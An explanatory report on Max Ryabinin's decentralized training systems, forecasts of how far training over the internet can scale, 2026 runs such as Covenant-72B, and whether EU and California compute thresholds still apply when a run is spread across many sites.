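# Max Ryabinin's decentralized training research in the debate over AI compute governance

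## What did Ryabinin's systems show about training outside datacenters?

Compute governance is the regulation of AI through the computing power used to build it. It relies on the fact that training a large model has normally taken many specialized chips in one place, connected by very fast links. A building full of such chips is expensive and hard to hide, and a government can find out who owns it and how much computation its customers run there. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) write in *SWARM Parallelism* that the usual methods for training models too big for one chip need so much traffic between machines that people run them in dedicated clusters, which only a few well-funded organizations can afford.

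Between 2020 and 2023, Max Ryabinin and a changing group of co-authors built a series of systems that trained or ran neural networks without a cluster. The systems used cheap, mismatched machines with ordinary network connections, and they kept working when machines dropped out. If the approach scales, a regulator who watches only large datacenters could miss some large training runs.

Ryabinin worked as a senior research scientist at Yandex Research, part of the Russian technology company Yandex, and completed a doctorate at HSE University in 2023. According to a conference biography, AI Engineer's *Max Ryabinin*, he co-created Hivemind, an open-source library for training across unreliable networks, and in 2021 and 2022 chaired the engineering and scaling group of BigScience, the collaboration behind the language model BLOOM. As of 2026, he is vice president of model shaping at the company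 Together AI. His thesis, *Методы и проблемы децентрализованного глубинного обучения* ("Methods and Problems of Decentralized Deep Learning"), brings together three of the papers below. All are joint work, and Ryabinin is not always the first author.

### Parallel training and slow links

A neural network learns from batches of examples. For each batch, the computer calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model), and applies it. Large training runs repeat this step many thousands of times, so engineers split each step among many nodes, each of which is one machine or one tightly connected group of machines.

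In data parallelism, every node holds the whole model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The nodes then average their gradients to keep their copies of the model identical. Ryabinin and colleagues give the example of a model with one billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each gradient is 2 gigabytes, and every node has to send that much at every step. This takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) per second.

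Clusters average gradients with a family of protocols called all-reduce. In a simple version, each node collects a different slice of the gradient from all the others, averages it and sends the result back. This spreads the load evenly, but every node has to wait for the slowest one, and a single failed node stalls the whole process.

In pipeline parallelism, each node holds only some of the model's layers. A node runs its layers on the data and passes the intermediate results, or activations, to the node that holds the next layers. Gradients come back along the same chain. No machine needs room for the whole model, but if one node disappears, training stops.

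In *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) explained why both methods suit a network of volunteers poorly. They assumed home connections of 100 megabits per second with delays of 20 to 250 milliseconds, and expected 5 to 20% of the computers to fail at least once a day. Data parallelism often needs hundreds of megabytes per second between all participants. Their alternative, Learning@home, split a model into many small sub-networks ("experts") on volunteers' PCs, so that each input passed through only a few of them and the system could skip any that did not respond. They tested it only at small scale, with artificial delays and a few rented cloud machines, on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits.

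### Moshpit SGD: averaging in small groups

*Moshpit SGD* (Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2021) returned to plain data parallelism but changed the averaging step so that nodes average in small groups, with new groups every round. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, means training by repeated gradient steps.

Suppose nine nodes hold the numbers 1 to 9 in a 3×3 grid. In the first round, each row averages its numbers, so the nodes in the top row (1, 2 and 3) all hold 2, those in the middle row hold 5 and those in the bottom row hold 8. In the second round, each column averages its numbers. Every column contains a 2, a 5 and an 8, so every node ends up with 5, the exact mean of all nine numbers, after exchanging data with only four others. The same method gives 1,024 nodes their exact mean in two rounds, using groups of 32. If a node fails partway through, only its group loses a round.

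The nodes form groups without a central server. They find each other through a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants store jointly. Within a group, each node averages a different slice of the data, and the slice's number becomes the node's group label for the next round. Two nodes that have just worked together therefore always end up in different groups.

With nodes missing, the grid has holes and the mean is only approximate. For a simplified version with random groups, Ryabinin and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the expected squared error by (r − 1)/N + r/N², where N is the number of nodes and r the number of groups. For 1,024 nodes in 32 groups, that is about 0.03, so each round removes about 97% of the expected squared error. Older "gossip" methods, in which each node averages only with a few neighbours, converge at a speed that depends on the network's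 layout. In simulation, ordinary all-reduce still did better when no nodes failed. Once each node had a 0.5% chance of failing per round, it needed far too many retries, as one would expect, because all 1,024 nodes get through a round only about 0.6% of the time.

The team then trained two real models. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 81 graphics processors (GPUs) of three types in two datacenters and an office within 300 km of each other. Moshpit SGD reached 75% accuracy 1.3 times faster than the competing gossip methods. They trained ALBERT-large, a small language model with 18 million parameters, on 66 "preemptible" GPUs, which the owner rents out cheaply and can take back at any moment. These GPUs were on three continents, with connections of 100 to 1,500 megabits per second, and trained the model 1.5 times faster than one conventional server with eight V100 datacenter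 GPUs.

That second result is about cost, since the scattered fleet was less expensive to rent per hour than the server. The fleet had almost three times the server's raw compute, so it used its hardware less efficiently, partly because only 30 to 66 of its machines were active at any one time.

### DeDLOC and a model trained by volunteers

Volunteers bring a wider mix of machines, including gaming PCs, office computers without a GPU, and laptops with slow internet connections. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues designed DeDLOC for these volunteers in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (2021). Ryabinin led the research, and Michael Diskin developed the method for assigning jobs.

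Computing gradients and averaging them happen at the same time, so the slower job limits the training speed. In simplified form, the number of training steps per second is the smaller of S/B and G/P. S is the number of examples the computing nodes process per second together, and B is the number of examples in a batch. G is the number of averaged values per second that reach the node receiving them most slowly, and P is the number of parameters. If the volunteers process 400 examples per second towards a batch of 4,000, computing the gradients takes 10 seconds. If the averages for a model of 17 million parameters arrive at a million per second, averaging takes 17 seconds. Averaging is then the bottleneck, and training speeds up if some machines stop computing gradients and use their bandwidth for averaging.

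DeDLOC divides the work among participants by solving an optimization problem. It does this about twice a minute as people come and go, taking under 50 milliseconds each time. A machine with a good connection and no GPU is assigned to average gradients for the others. If one participant has a very fast connection, it acts as a central server. The scheme becomes ordinary all-reduce when all participants are alike. On a mixed set of 24 nodes, it averaged gradients 1.9 times faster than all-reduce.

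Departures matter less in DeDLOC because the batch size is large and fixed in advance. Each node adds up gradients at its own pace while a shared counter tracks the total, and the nodes average their gradients and take a step only when the group reaches the target. If someone leaves, the batch fills more slowly, but the next step still uses a full batch. A newcomer downloads the current model from another node and starts contributing. At least one stable machine must always be online to let newcomers in, but it can be a cheap server without a GPU.

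Diskin and colleagues tested this with 40 volunteers, 30 of whom spoke Bengali. Together they trained sahajBERT, an ALBERT-large model for Bengali, a language with over 230 million native speakers but few models of its own. The volunteers contributed 91 devices, of which 15 to 35 were usually active at once, and the researchers added 16 preemptible cloud GPUs. The model converged in 8 days, 1.8 times as fast as a baseline on eight V100s, and the two learning curves were virtually identical when compared step by step. The average volunteer device used 6.95 gigabytes of traffic per hour, or about 15 megabits per second, which is comparable to streaming high-quality video.

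The team compared the finished model with others on two Bengali tasks, picking out names in text (F1 score) and sorting news articles by topic (accuracy):

| Model | Names (F1) | News topics (accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bnRoBERTa (Bengali only) | 82.32 | 80.94 |
| IndicBERT (12 languages) | 92.52 | 74.46 |
| XLM-R Large (100 languages) | 96.48 | 90.05 |
| sahajBERT | 95.45 | 91.97 |

SahajBERT has 17 million parameters, while XLM-R has 560 million and took five hundred datacenter GPUs to train. The comparison somewhat favors sahajBERT, since XLM-R covers a hundred languages and the test uses only one. The matching learning curves are better evidence, because they indicate that volunteers' machines did the same training a server would have.

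Of the training runs described here, sahajBERT comes closest to decentralized training in the full sense, in which many independent parties pool machines over the internet to train one model. But some of its hardware was in datacenters. The researchers used 16 cloud GPUs of their own, and volunteers got instructions for contributing through free cloud platforms.

### SWARM: models too big for one machine

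Moshpit SGD and DeDLOC both require every node that computes gradients to have room for the whole model. SWARM removes this requirement by using pipeline parallelism, which splits the model's layers into stages held by different nodes. It assigns several nodes to each stage, all holding the same layers, which makes the pipeline less fragile than a chain of single nodes. When a node finishes processing a piece of data, the system sends the results to a node at the next stage, favoring faster nodes so that a machine that takes half as long gets twice as much work. If the chosen node does not respond, the data goes to another with the same layers. Training continues as long as every stage has at least one live node.

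A stage can still lose too many nodes and hold up the others. SWARM therefore compares the stages' queues at regular intervals, every 300 seconds in the main run, and moves a node from the least busy stage to the busiest. The node then downloads the new stage's layers. Ryabinin and colleagues tested how much this helps by replaying 32 hours of real node arrivals and departures. By the last hour, a pipeline without rebalancing ran at 45% of the best possible throughput, and one with rebalancing ran at 89%.

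The paper's explanation for why home-grade connections can suffice for a large model is the "square-cube law," under which computation grows faster than communication as the model gets wider. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations, but the result contains only n² numbers to send. In a language model, doubling the width of a layer doubles the traffic per token (a word or piece of a word) but roughly quadruples the computation. Each node in a wider model therefore computes for longer per megabit it sends, so a slow connection slows training less.

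Measurements support this. At 500 megabits per second, GPUs were busy 18% of the time when running layers 768 units wide, and 82% of the time with layers as wide as those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Adding a delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly what is typical between continents, reduced the time GPUs were busy to under 3% for the narrow layers and 60% for the wide ones.

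The law covers the traffic between stages. Nodes within a stage hold copies of the same layers and still have to average their gradients, which creates traffic that grows with the number of parameters. Later low-communication methods such as DiLoCo reduce this traffic by exchanging updates rarely. SWARM's main experiment kept it small by using a three-stage model in which the 16 layers within each stage shared one set of parameters. That left 1.01 billion parameters to synchronize, in a model that took as much computation as an ordinary one with 13 billion. The team also compressed activations and gradients to 8 bits per number.

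They trained this model for about four weeks on 400 preemptible T4s, which are modest datacenter GPUs, and its learning curve resembled that of a conventional run on 128 much stronger A100s. Much of the system's speed came from sharing parameters between layers. In a separate throughput test, the T4s reached 92% of their best-case speed with shared layers and 46% with standard ones.

In the abstract, Ryabinin and colleagues give the network's bandwidth as less than 200 megabits per second. But they measured that keeping a T4 fully busy takes 318 megabits per second for upload and 398 for download, and they add roughly 100 more for averaging gradients and other overhead. Probably the lower speed is enough to train and the higher one is needed to train without idle chips. Both are far below the speeds of links inside a cluster.

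The 400 machines were rented instances on a public cloud network, so the run took place in datacenters rather than strangers' homes, though not in a purpose-built training cluster. It showed that the method tolerates slow links and nodes dropping out when training a model with one billion parameters. The more immediate benefit was lower cost. In a smaller test, 32 preemptible T4s trained an ALBERT model to a given quality for $498, compared with $1,374 for eight reliable V100s.

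### Petals: running models that already exist

Petals is often listed with the systems above, but it lets people run and adapt a large model that someone else has already trained, not pretrain a new one. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *PETALS*, built it around BLOOM, whose 176 billion parameters take up 352 gigabytes. Holding them takes 44 consumer GPUs with 8 gigabytes of memory each, or 22 if the parameters are compressed to 8 bits.

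Each server in the network holds a run of consecutive layers. The user's own computer turns the text into numbers, looks for the fastest chain of servers, sends the data through it and picks the next token from the output. It also keeps a copy of everything it has sent, so a replacement can take over from a server that disappears without starting the text over. To adapt the model to a new task, users train a small set of extra parameters that stay on their side. The servers pass gradients back but never change BLOOM itself, so many people can run different training jobs on the same servers at once.

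*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Petals generated 0.83 tokens per second on 14 real servers in Europe and North America, with connections of 100 to 1,000 megabits per second. Someone with a single GPU would usually rely on offloading, which swaps the model in and out of ordinary memory and had a theoretical maximum of 0.18 tokens per second. Petals was at least ten times faster than offloading's measured speed. It also ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three T4 GPUs at 2.3 tokens per second.

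These speeds are weak evidence about training, which can require servers to exchange far more data. To generate one token with a model of this size, a server passes on about 24 kilobytes, while a full gradient for BLOOM, at two bytes per parameter, would be 352 gigabytes.

### Limits that the authors state

The largest model that any of these systems trained from scratch had one billion distinct parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's count. Ryabinin and colleagues advise against using SWARM for smaller models, and they expect standard methods to be more efficient in a uniform cluster. Long pipelines also waste time because the last stages sit idle until the first batch reaches them. The known remedy is to let nodes update without waiting for each other, but this might harm training, and the team did not investigate it.

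Diskin and colleagues also treat how to recruit volunteers as an open question. They chose to train a Bengali model partly because a community stood to benefit from it. Ryabinin and Gusev expected people to be more willing to lend their computers to game-playing agents or pandemic research than to soil science.

Trust is the harder problem. A participant can send back false results, by accident or on purpose, and Ryabinin and Gusev warned that a single bad sub-network could corrupt the whole model's output and spread the damage through its gradients. They also warned that attackers could hijack a project, or secretly use hacked computers for training, as criminals already do to mine cryptocurrency. In the sahajBERT run, the organizers dealt with this by keeping a list of approved participants, so volunteers could not join anonymously.

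Petals also has a privacy problem, because whoever serves the first layers can reconstruct the user's text. Borzunov and colleagues recommend that anyone with sensitive data use only trusted servers or set up a private network. To deter false outputs, they propose a deposit that a server's owner would forfeit if someone proved the server's results wrong. That would make cheating costly, they write, but some wrong answers would still get through.

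## How far do forecasters think training over the internet can scale?

Jaime Sevilla wrote *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) for the research organization Epoch AI after a team there reviewed more than 100 papers. Sevilla concludes that slow connections probably won't prevent very large training runs over the internet. Hardware is the scarcer resource, and Sevilla thinks decentralized projects are unlikely to gather enough of it to match the biggest AI companies this decade.

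Sevilla cites Ryabinin's papers in the technical half of this argument. SWARM is an example of pipeline parallelism over slow links, and a footnote cites it again as evidence that good engineering can manage mismatched machines that join and leave. Learning@home is cited as a way to split a model's experts across nodes. The article does not mention Moshpit SGD, DeDLOC or Petals. Sevilla thanks Ryabinin and six other people for comments, including developers of several rival systems, but this doesn't establish whether Ryabinin agrees with the forecast.

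### Fitting a large model through a slow connection

Sevilla estimates how long ordinary data parallelism would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Training on the model's 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million would take about 235,000 steps. At every step, each node would have to send and receive 671 billion 32-bit corrections, which would take about 8 days, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

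Low-communication training reduces this number in several ways. In DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each node trains its own copy of the model for many "inner" steps without communicating with the others, then sends the total change in its parameters. The nodes average these changes, apply the average to the shared model and start again from the updated model. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so this is not equivalent to ordinary training, but Douillard and colleagues could take up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality. Exchanging changes every 500 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 500, which reduces the 5,000 years to about 10.

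Nodes can also send less each time. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, and going from 32 bits to 4 cuts the traffic by another factor of eight, which brings the DeepSeek example down to a little over a year. Sparsification means sending only some of the changes, usually the largest. The node can keep a running total of what it left out and add it to later updates, so small changes are delayed rather than lost. A later version of the method, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times while the chips keep computing, so the chips spend less time idle.

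Sevilla estimates how much further training over the internet can scale by starting from INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect and its partners trained on a trillion tokens. Ryabinin is a co-author of its technical report. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on real numbers. The usual estimate is six FLOP per parameter per token, so INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. It used 100 inner steps and 8-bit numbers. With 4-bit numbers, and only a quarter of them sent, the same connections could support training a model eight times larger. A larger model needs proportionally more data, so the training run could use 64 times as much compute.

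Overlapping the data exchange with computation adds a little more. Sevilla estimates that it allows a model 2.7 times larger, rounds this down to 2, and counts that as four times the compute. INTELLECT-1's nodes computed for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for 7, so overlapping the two would allow a model five times larger if the cluster stayed the same size. The estimate is lower because a larger model would normally get a larger cluster, which finishes each round sooner and leaves less time for the exchange.

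Multiplying these gains gives about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is close to GPT-4's scale, but the largest runs of 2025 were tens of times bigger. The claim that frontier-scale training over the internet is feasible therefore depends partly on Sevilla's judgment that enough other techniques exist and that some of them will combine well. Sevilla acknowledges that developers haven't tested many of these techniques at scale or together.

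The company Pluralis Research uses pipeline parallelism instead. It compresses the results that pass between layers by up to 100 times. It has used this method to train a model with 8 billion parameters, and another with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its initial training, suits scattered machines better. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Producing attempts takes most of the machine time, and a machine can do it with a copy of the model a few updates old. Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 nodes this way to train INTELLECT-2, and the machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training. However, INTELLECT-2 started from an existing 32-billion-parameter model, and Prime Intellect trained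 the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting.

### The cost of adding nodes

DiLoCo gets less efficient as more nodes join, because more copies of the model drift apart. Sevilla takes the size of this effect from a 2025 study by Zachary Charles and colleagues, in which going from one node to eight hurt the model as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5.

If every further eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the penalty by 1.5, the penalty is 2.25 at 64 nodes, about 3.4 at 512 and about 6 at 10,000. A network of 10,000 nodes would then do the useful work of fewer than 1,700. The sixfold figure is only a rough guide, because it is extrapolated from eight nodes to more than a thousand times as many.

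The penalty depends on the number of nodes, and a node can be anything from one gaming PC to a whole datacenter. By the same rule, the penalty for 20 nodes is a factor of only 1.8. An organizer therefore has a good reason to admit a few participants with a lot of hardware each rather than a crowd of volunteers.

### Where the hardware would come from

In December 2025, Sevilla estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Their compute had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while that of frontier runs was growing about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. A gap of exactly 1,000 times would close in five years, but Sevilla estimates five and a half, which would put the crossover in mid-2031.

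There is plenty of hardware in principle. Sevilla counts AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s (Nvidia's standard datacenter GPU of recent years) worldwide, and the largest single datacenters each hold less than 2% of that. Sevilla uses two earlier networks to estimate how much of this hardware a decentralized project could get.

Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. A hundred days at that rate gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation.

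That conversion is generous because protein simulations divide into pieces that volunteers' machines can work on separately, whereas machines training one model have to keep exchanging updates. It also assumes that the network runs at its peak speed for the full hundred days. Sevilla's estimate of a large datacenter's training speed assumes that chips achieve 30% of their theoretical maximum. Applying that 30% and the sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes to Folding@home leaves about 10²⁴ FLOP. Newer consumer chips would raise that estimate, but the limit for volunteer training could easily be ten times lower than the headline figure.

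The Bitcoin comparison is about investment, since specialized mining chips can't train a neural network. Miners have spent roughly $30 billion on equipment and buildings. The same money spent on AI hardware would pay for about a gigawatt of datacenter capacity, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Sevilla doesn't lower that figure to account for spreading the capacity across the internet. Miners bought their machines because the Bitcoin network pays them, and a training network would need a comparable source of income, either from customers who pay for the model or from investors who want the network's token.

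Sevilla infers from these two cases that decentralized runs could grow by another 50 to 5,000 times, and that the current pace could last three to six years. The second inference doesn't follow from the first. At the current pace of 20 times a year, runs would grow 50-fold in about 16 months and 5,000-fold in less than three years.

This makes the 2031 crossover look even less likely than Sevilla suggests. If the same trends continued, a frontier run in 2031 would take around 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a thousand times the Bitcoin ceiling. Even conventional training may not reach that size by then, since Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that moving data starts to limit scaling beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The crossover date is best read as a measure of how fast decentralized training had been growing from a tiny base.

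### Ordinary computers and linked datacenters

Ege Erdil, also of Epoch AI, was more pessimistic in 2025, saying that training a frontier model on ordinary computers is nearly impossible. Erdil's objection, in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, is that chips in a training run exchange updates several times a second, and every movement of information across a chip or cable adds overhead.

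By contrast, Pluralis argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that no core technical obstacle remains. It accepts that internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a datacenter, but argues that methods designed for low bandwidth can make up the difference. Pluralis builds decentralized training systems, so it has an interest in this being true.

Sevilla and Erdil disagree less than they seem to. DiLoCo removes the need for constant updates, since nodes can go half an hour without contact. But it doesn't make training on ordinary computers feasible at this scale, because every node still has to hold a full copy of the model, and no home PC's GPU has enough memory for one with hundreds of billions of parameters. Pipeline methods like SWARM remove that requirement, but nodes then have to send data to each other all the time. The largest runs over the internet have so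 far used datacenter GPUs, so they provide little evidence about whether Erdil was wrong.

Large companies face a much easier version of the problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from training in which "hyperscalers," the biggest cloud companies, spread a run over several of their own clusters. This report calls the second kind multi-datacenter training. Companies have a reason to do it because several gigawatts of power are hard to find in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

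Such a company owns all the machines, can lay dedicated fiber between them and doesn't have to persuade strangers to take part. Sevilla expects frontier companies to stay with this approach and leave the public internet to smaller firms. Evidence that training works across distant sites is therefore much stronger for a company like Google or Microsoft than for a group of volunteers.

### What happened in 2026

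The biggest test so far was already under way when Sevilla's forecast came out. Templar's *Checkpoint One* dates the start of the run to September 12, 2025, and gives a goal of at least 1.2 trillion tokens. The run produced a model with 72 billion parameters, and Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe it as the largest collaborative training run over the internet. Anyone with the right hardware could join, whereas they cite DeDLOC as an example of earlier work that relied on approved participants.

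Open participation meant dealing with the bad contributions that Ryabinin and Gusev had worried about. A system called Gauntlet tests each participant's updates by applying them to the model and measuring whether its predictions improve on a small sample of data. If an update helps more on random data than on the participant's assigned data, the score turns negative, since the participant may have copied someone else's work. Gauntlet picks the best-scoring updates in each round and scales them so that no single one can dominate the average. A blockchain network called Bittensor pays the contributors in its own cryptocurrency.

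Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, which combines DiLoCo with heavy compression. Each node took 30 inner steps, then sent one in every 64 values, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position. These 14 bits replace 64 numbers of 32 bits each, which makes an update 146 times smaller.

Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, which trained a much smaller model, the figure was about 82%. Lidin and colleagues give the connection limits as 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which looks too low. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 20 of them at that speed would take over ten minutes. The reported 70 seconds would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster.

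The finished Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a datacenter and released in 2023, scored 65.6% in the same comparison, though Llama did better on several other tests. Covenant-72B was also trained on fewer tokens, 1.1 trillion against 2 trillion. This is good evidence that training over the internet can produce a model of normal quality for its size. The earlier runs had not shown that. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the company Nous Research, scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give.

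The run also supports Sevilla's view that hardware is the bottleneck. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, among Nvidia's most powerful datacenter GPUs. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, but an average of only 16.9 took part in each round, out of a maximum of 20. The team had to stretch the training schedule because participation was low, even though it was paying people to join.

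Covenant-72B also provides a rough check on the Folding@home calculation. Epoch AI estimated that Covenant AI's network had an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which would produce about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred days. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixteenth of that, so a network's estimated speed can evidently be a poor guide to how much training it delivers.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar comparison in March 2026 in *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026). He put the number of chips behind Covenant-72B at about 160, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands behind a frontier model. He called Covenant-72B "a long way from the frontier" but worth tracking. He gave no date, but could imagine a future in which many of the models on people's own devices come from distributed training while proprietary models dominate the cloud.

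#### The trillion-parameter run

In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, and the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves took over the project under the name Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026) quotes his promise to train a trillion-parameter model. BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) gives the planned date as mid-to-late May.

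By August, Teutonic had delivered a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The model card, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, describes a contest that ran from June 2 to August 10. Participants took the current best model, trained it further on their own machines with whatever data and methods they liked, and submitted the result. If it predicted text better by a clear enough margin, it became everyone's new starting point, which happened 203 times in 2,163 attempts.

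The model beat Covenant-72B on MMLU, with 75.3%, but it isn't evidence that a pooled run can scale to a trillion parameters. Participants didn't combine their machines to compute each step, and the work behind losing entries didn't go into the final model. The model card also doesn't list how much compute anyone used. The project's next model is planned to have about 110 billion parameters, with only about 7 billion active for each token. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a copy of its card posted by greyAll, describes a file of untrained weights set to random numbers.

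#### The largest run as of December 2026

The record for number of parameters belongs to a system closer to Ryabinin's own approach. The company Macrocosmos split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages, with three GPUs per stage, across five datacenters in the United States. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, credits SWARM with inspiring how the system routes data between machines. Compression shrank the data passed between stages 64-fold, and training ran about 65% as fast as on the same chips in one place. Renting one of these GPUs costs as little as $1.25 an hour, compared with about $50 an hour for the eight B200s that a Covenant participant needed.

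But Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days because of the cost. The run had processed 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, matching that total would have taken nearly four years. Orion-100B is a test of whether the training system works, and Cruz presents it that way.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
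| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

By compute, which matters more for what a model can do, Covenant-72B appears to be the largest decentralized run as of December 2026. It used about 1.7 times as much as Consilience, the previous record holder. Had compute grown 20-fold a year since Consilience, the largest run would now be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than ten times larger than Covenant-72B. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* suggests one reason for the slowdown: after Consilience, the company chose to train several new models in parallel and focus on making them useful, since it had already shown the method could work. The gap between decentralized and frontier training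 widened in 2026 unless frontier training slowed just as sharply.

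## Can decentralized training defeat compute thresholds and datacenter oversight?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The European Union and California both use one. The debate over whether decentralized training defeats such rules often mixes a legal question with a practical one. The legal question is whether a duty still applies when a developer spreads a training run over many places. The practical question is whether, if the duty does apply, a regulator could detect a developer ignoring it.

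### What the thresholds count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still includes that figure. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

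The article sets no condition on where training takes place. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a provider makes a model by averaging the weights of several others, the compute used to train those models also counts. It would therefore be hard for a developer using DiLoCo to argue that each node had trained its own small model. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

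Providers can estimate total training compute from their hardware (number of chips × time × peak speed × average utilization) or, for most language models, from the model itself (6 × parameters × tokens). The second method suits a network whose members come and go, because it doesn't require a record of who took part. The Commission accepts an error of 30% in the estimate. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That is above 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose, but about a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold.

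Compute is harder to count for contests like Teutonic's. The guidelines include the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds on, so the 203 winning entries clearly all count. It is less clear whether the roughly 2,000 losing entries do. The Commission counts the compute used for discarded samples when a developer generates private training data and keeps only the best, but it leaves out failed experiments that only taught people something. If every entry took the same compute, including the losing entries would make the total about ten times larger.

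California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a higher threshold. AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This definition doesn't mention location either. The developer of a frontier model has to publish a transparency report and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

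A company that trains a model at a dozen sites therefore has the same duties as one that trains it in a single building, though spreading out the run can make a breach harder to detect.

### Who is responsible for a pooled run?

When independent participants pool their machines, regulators also have to identify who owes the duty. If a collaboration has a model developed and puts it on the EU market, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, wherever the coordinator is based. The collaboration itself may sometimes be the provider instead, which the Commission decides case by case. INTELLECT-1, Consilience, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B each had a company behind them, so finding a coordinator would not have been difficult.

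SB 53 is less clear. It defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used or intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations to do so. If a thousand participants each supply a thousandth of the compute, none of them comes close to that threshold, and the definition doesn't specify whether the organizer "used" everyone else's compute. The law's heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. That would probably exempt most decentralized projects, however large their models were.

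Timing is also a problem. An EU provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The law assumes that developers allocate their compute in advance and so know whether they will cross the threshold. But organizers of an open network can't be sure how many participants will join, as those behind Covenant-72B found. Under the guidelines, a provider that expects to stay below the threshold still has to track its compute during training.

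### Rules for cloud customers and single sites

Proposed know-your-customer rules would require cloud providers to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute from them. Checking every customer would be a huge burden, so lawmakers limit the checks to customers above some threshold. The policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) that this invites anyone who wants to avoid the checks to split a training run among several facilities.

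Ball's examples were SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, and a proposal from the US Department of Commerce. SB 53 puts its duties on developers instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a 2023 US executive order that used both approaches, requiring developers to report large training runs and cloud providers to report very large clusters. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

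| Rule | What triggers it | Does spreading out a run lift the duty? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Total compute used to train the model | No |
| California SB 53 | Total compute, and a "person" who used that much | No for a single company, unclear for a pool |
| Know-your-customer proposals | Compute that one customer uses at a provider | Possibly |
| Cluster reporting under the 2023 US order (revoked) | Capacity of a single cluster | Possibly |

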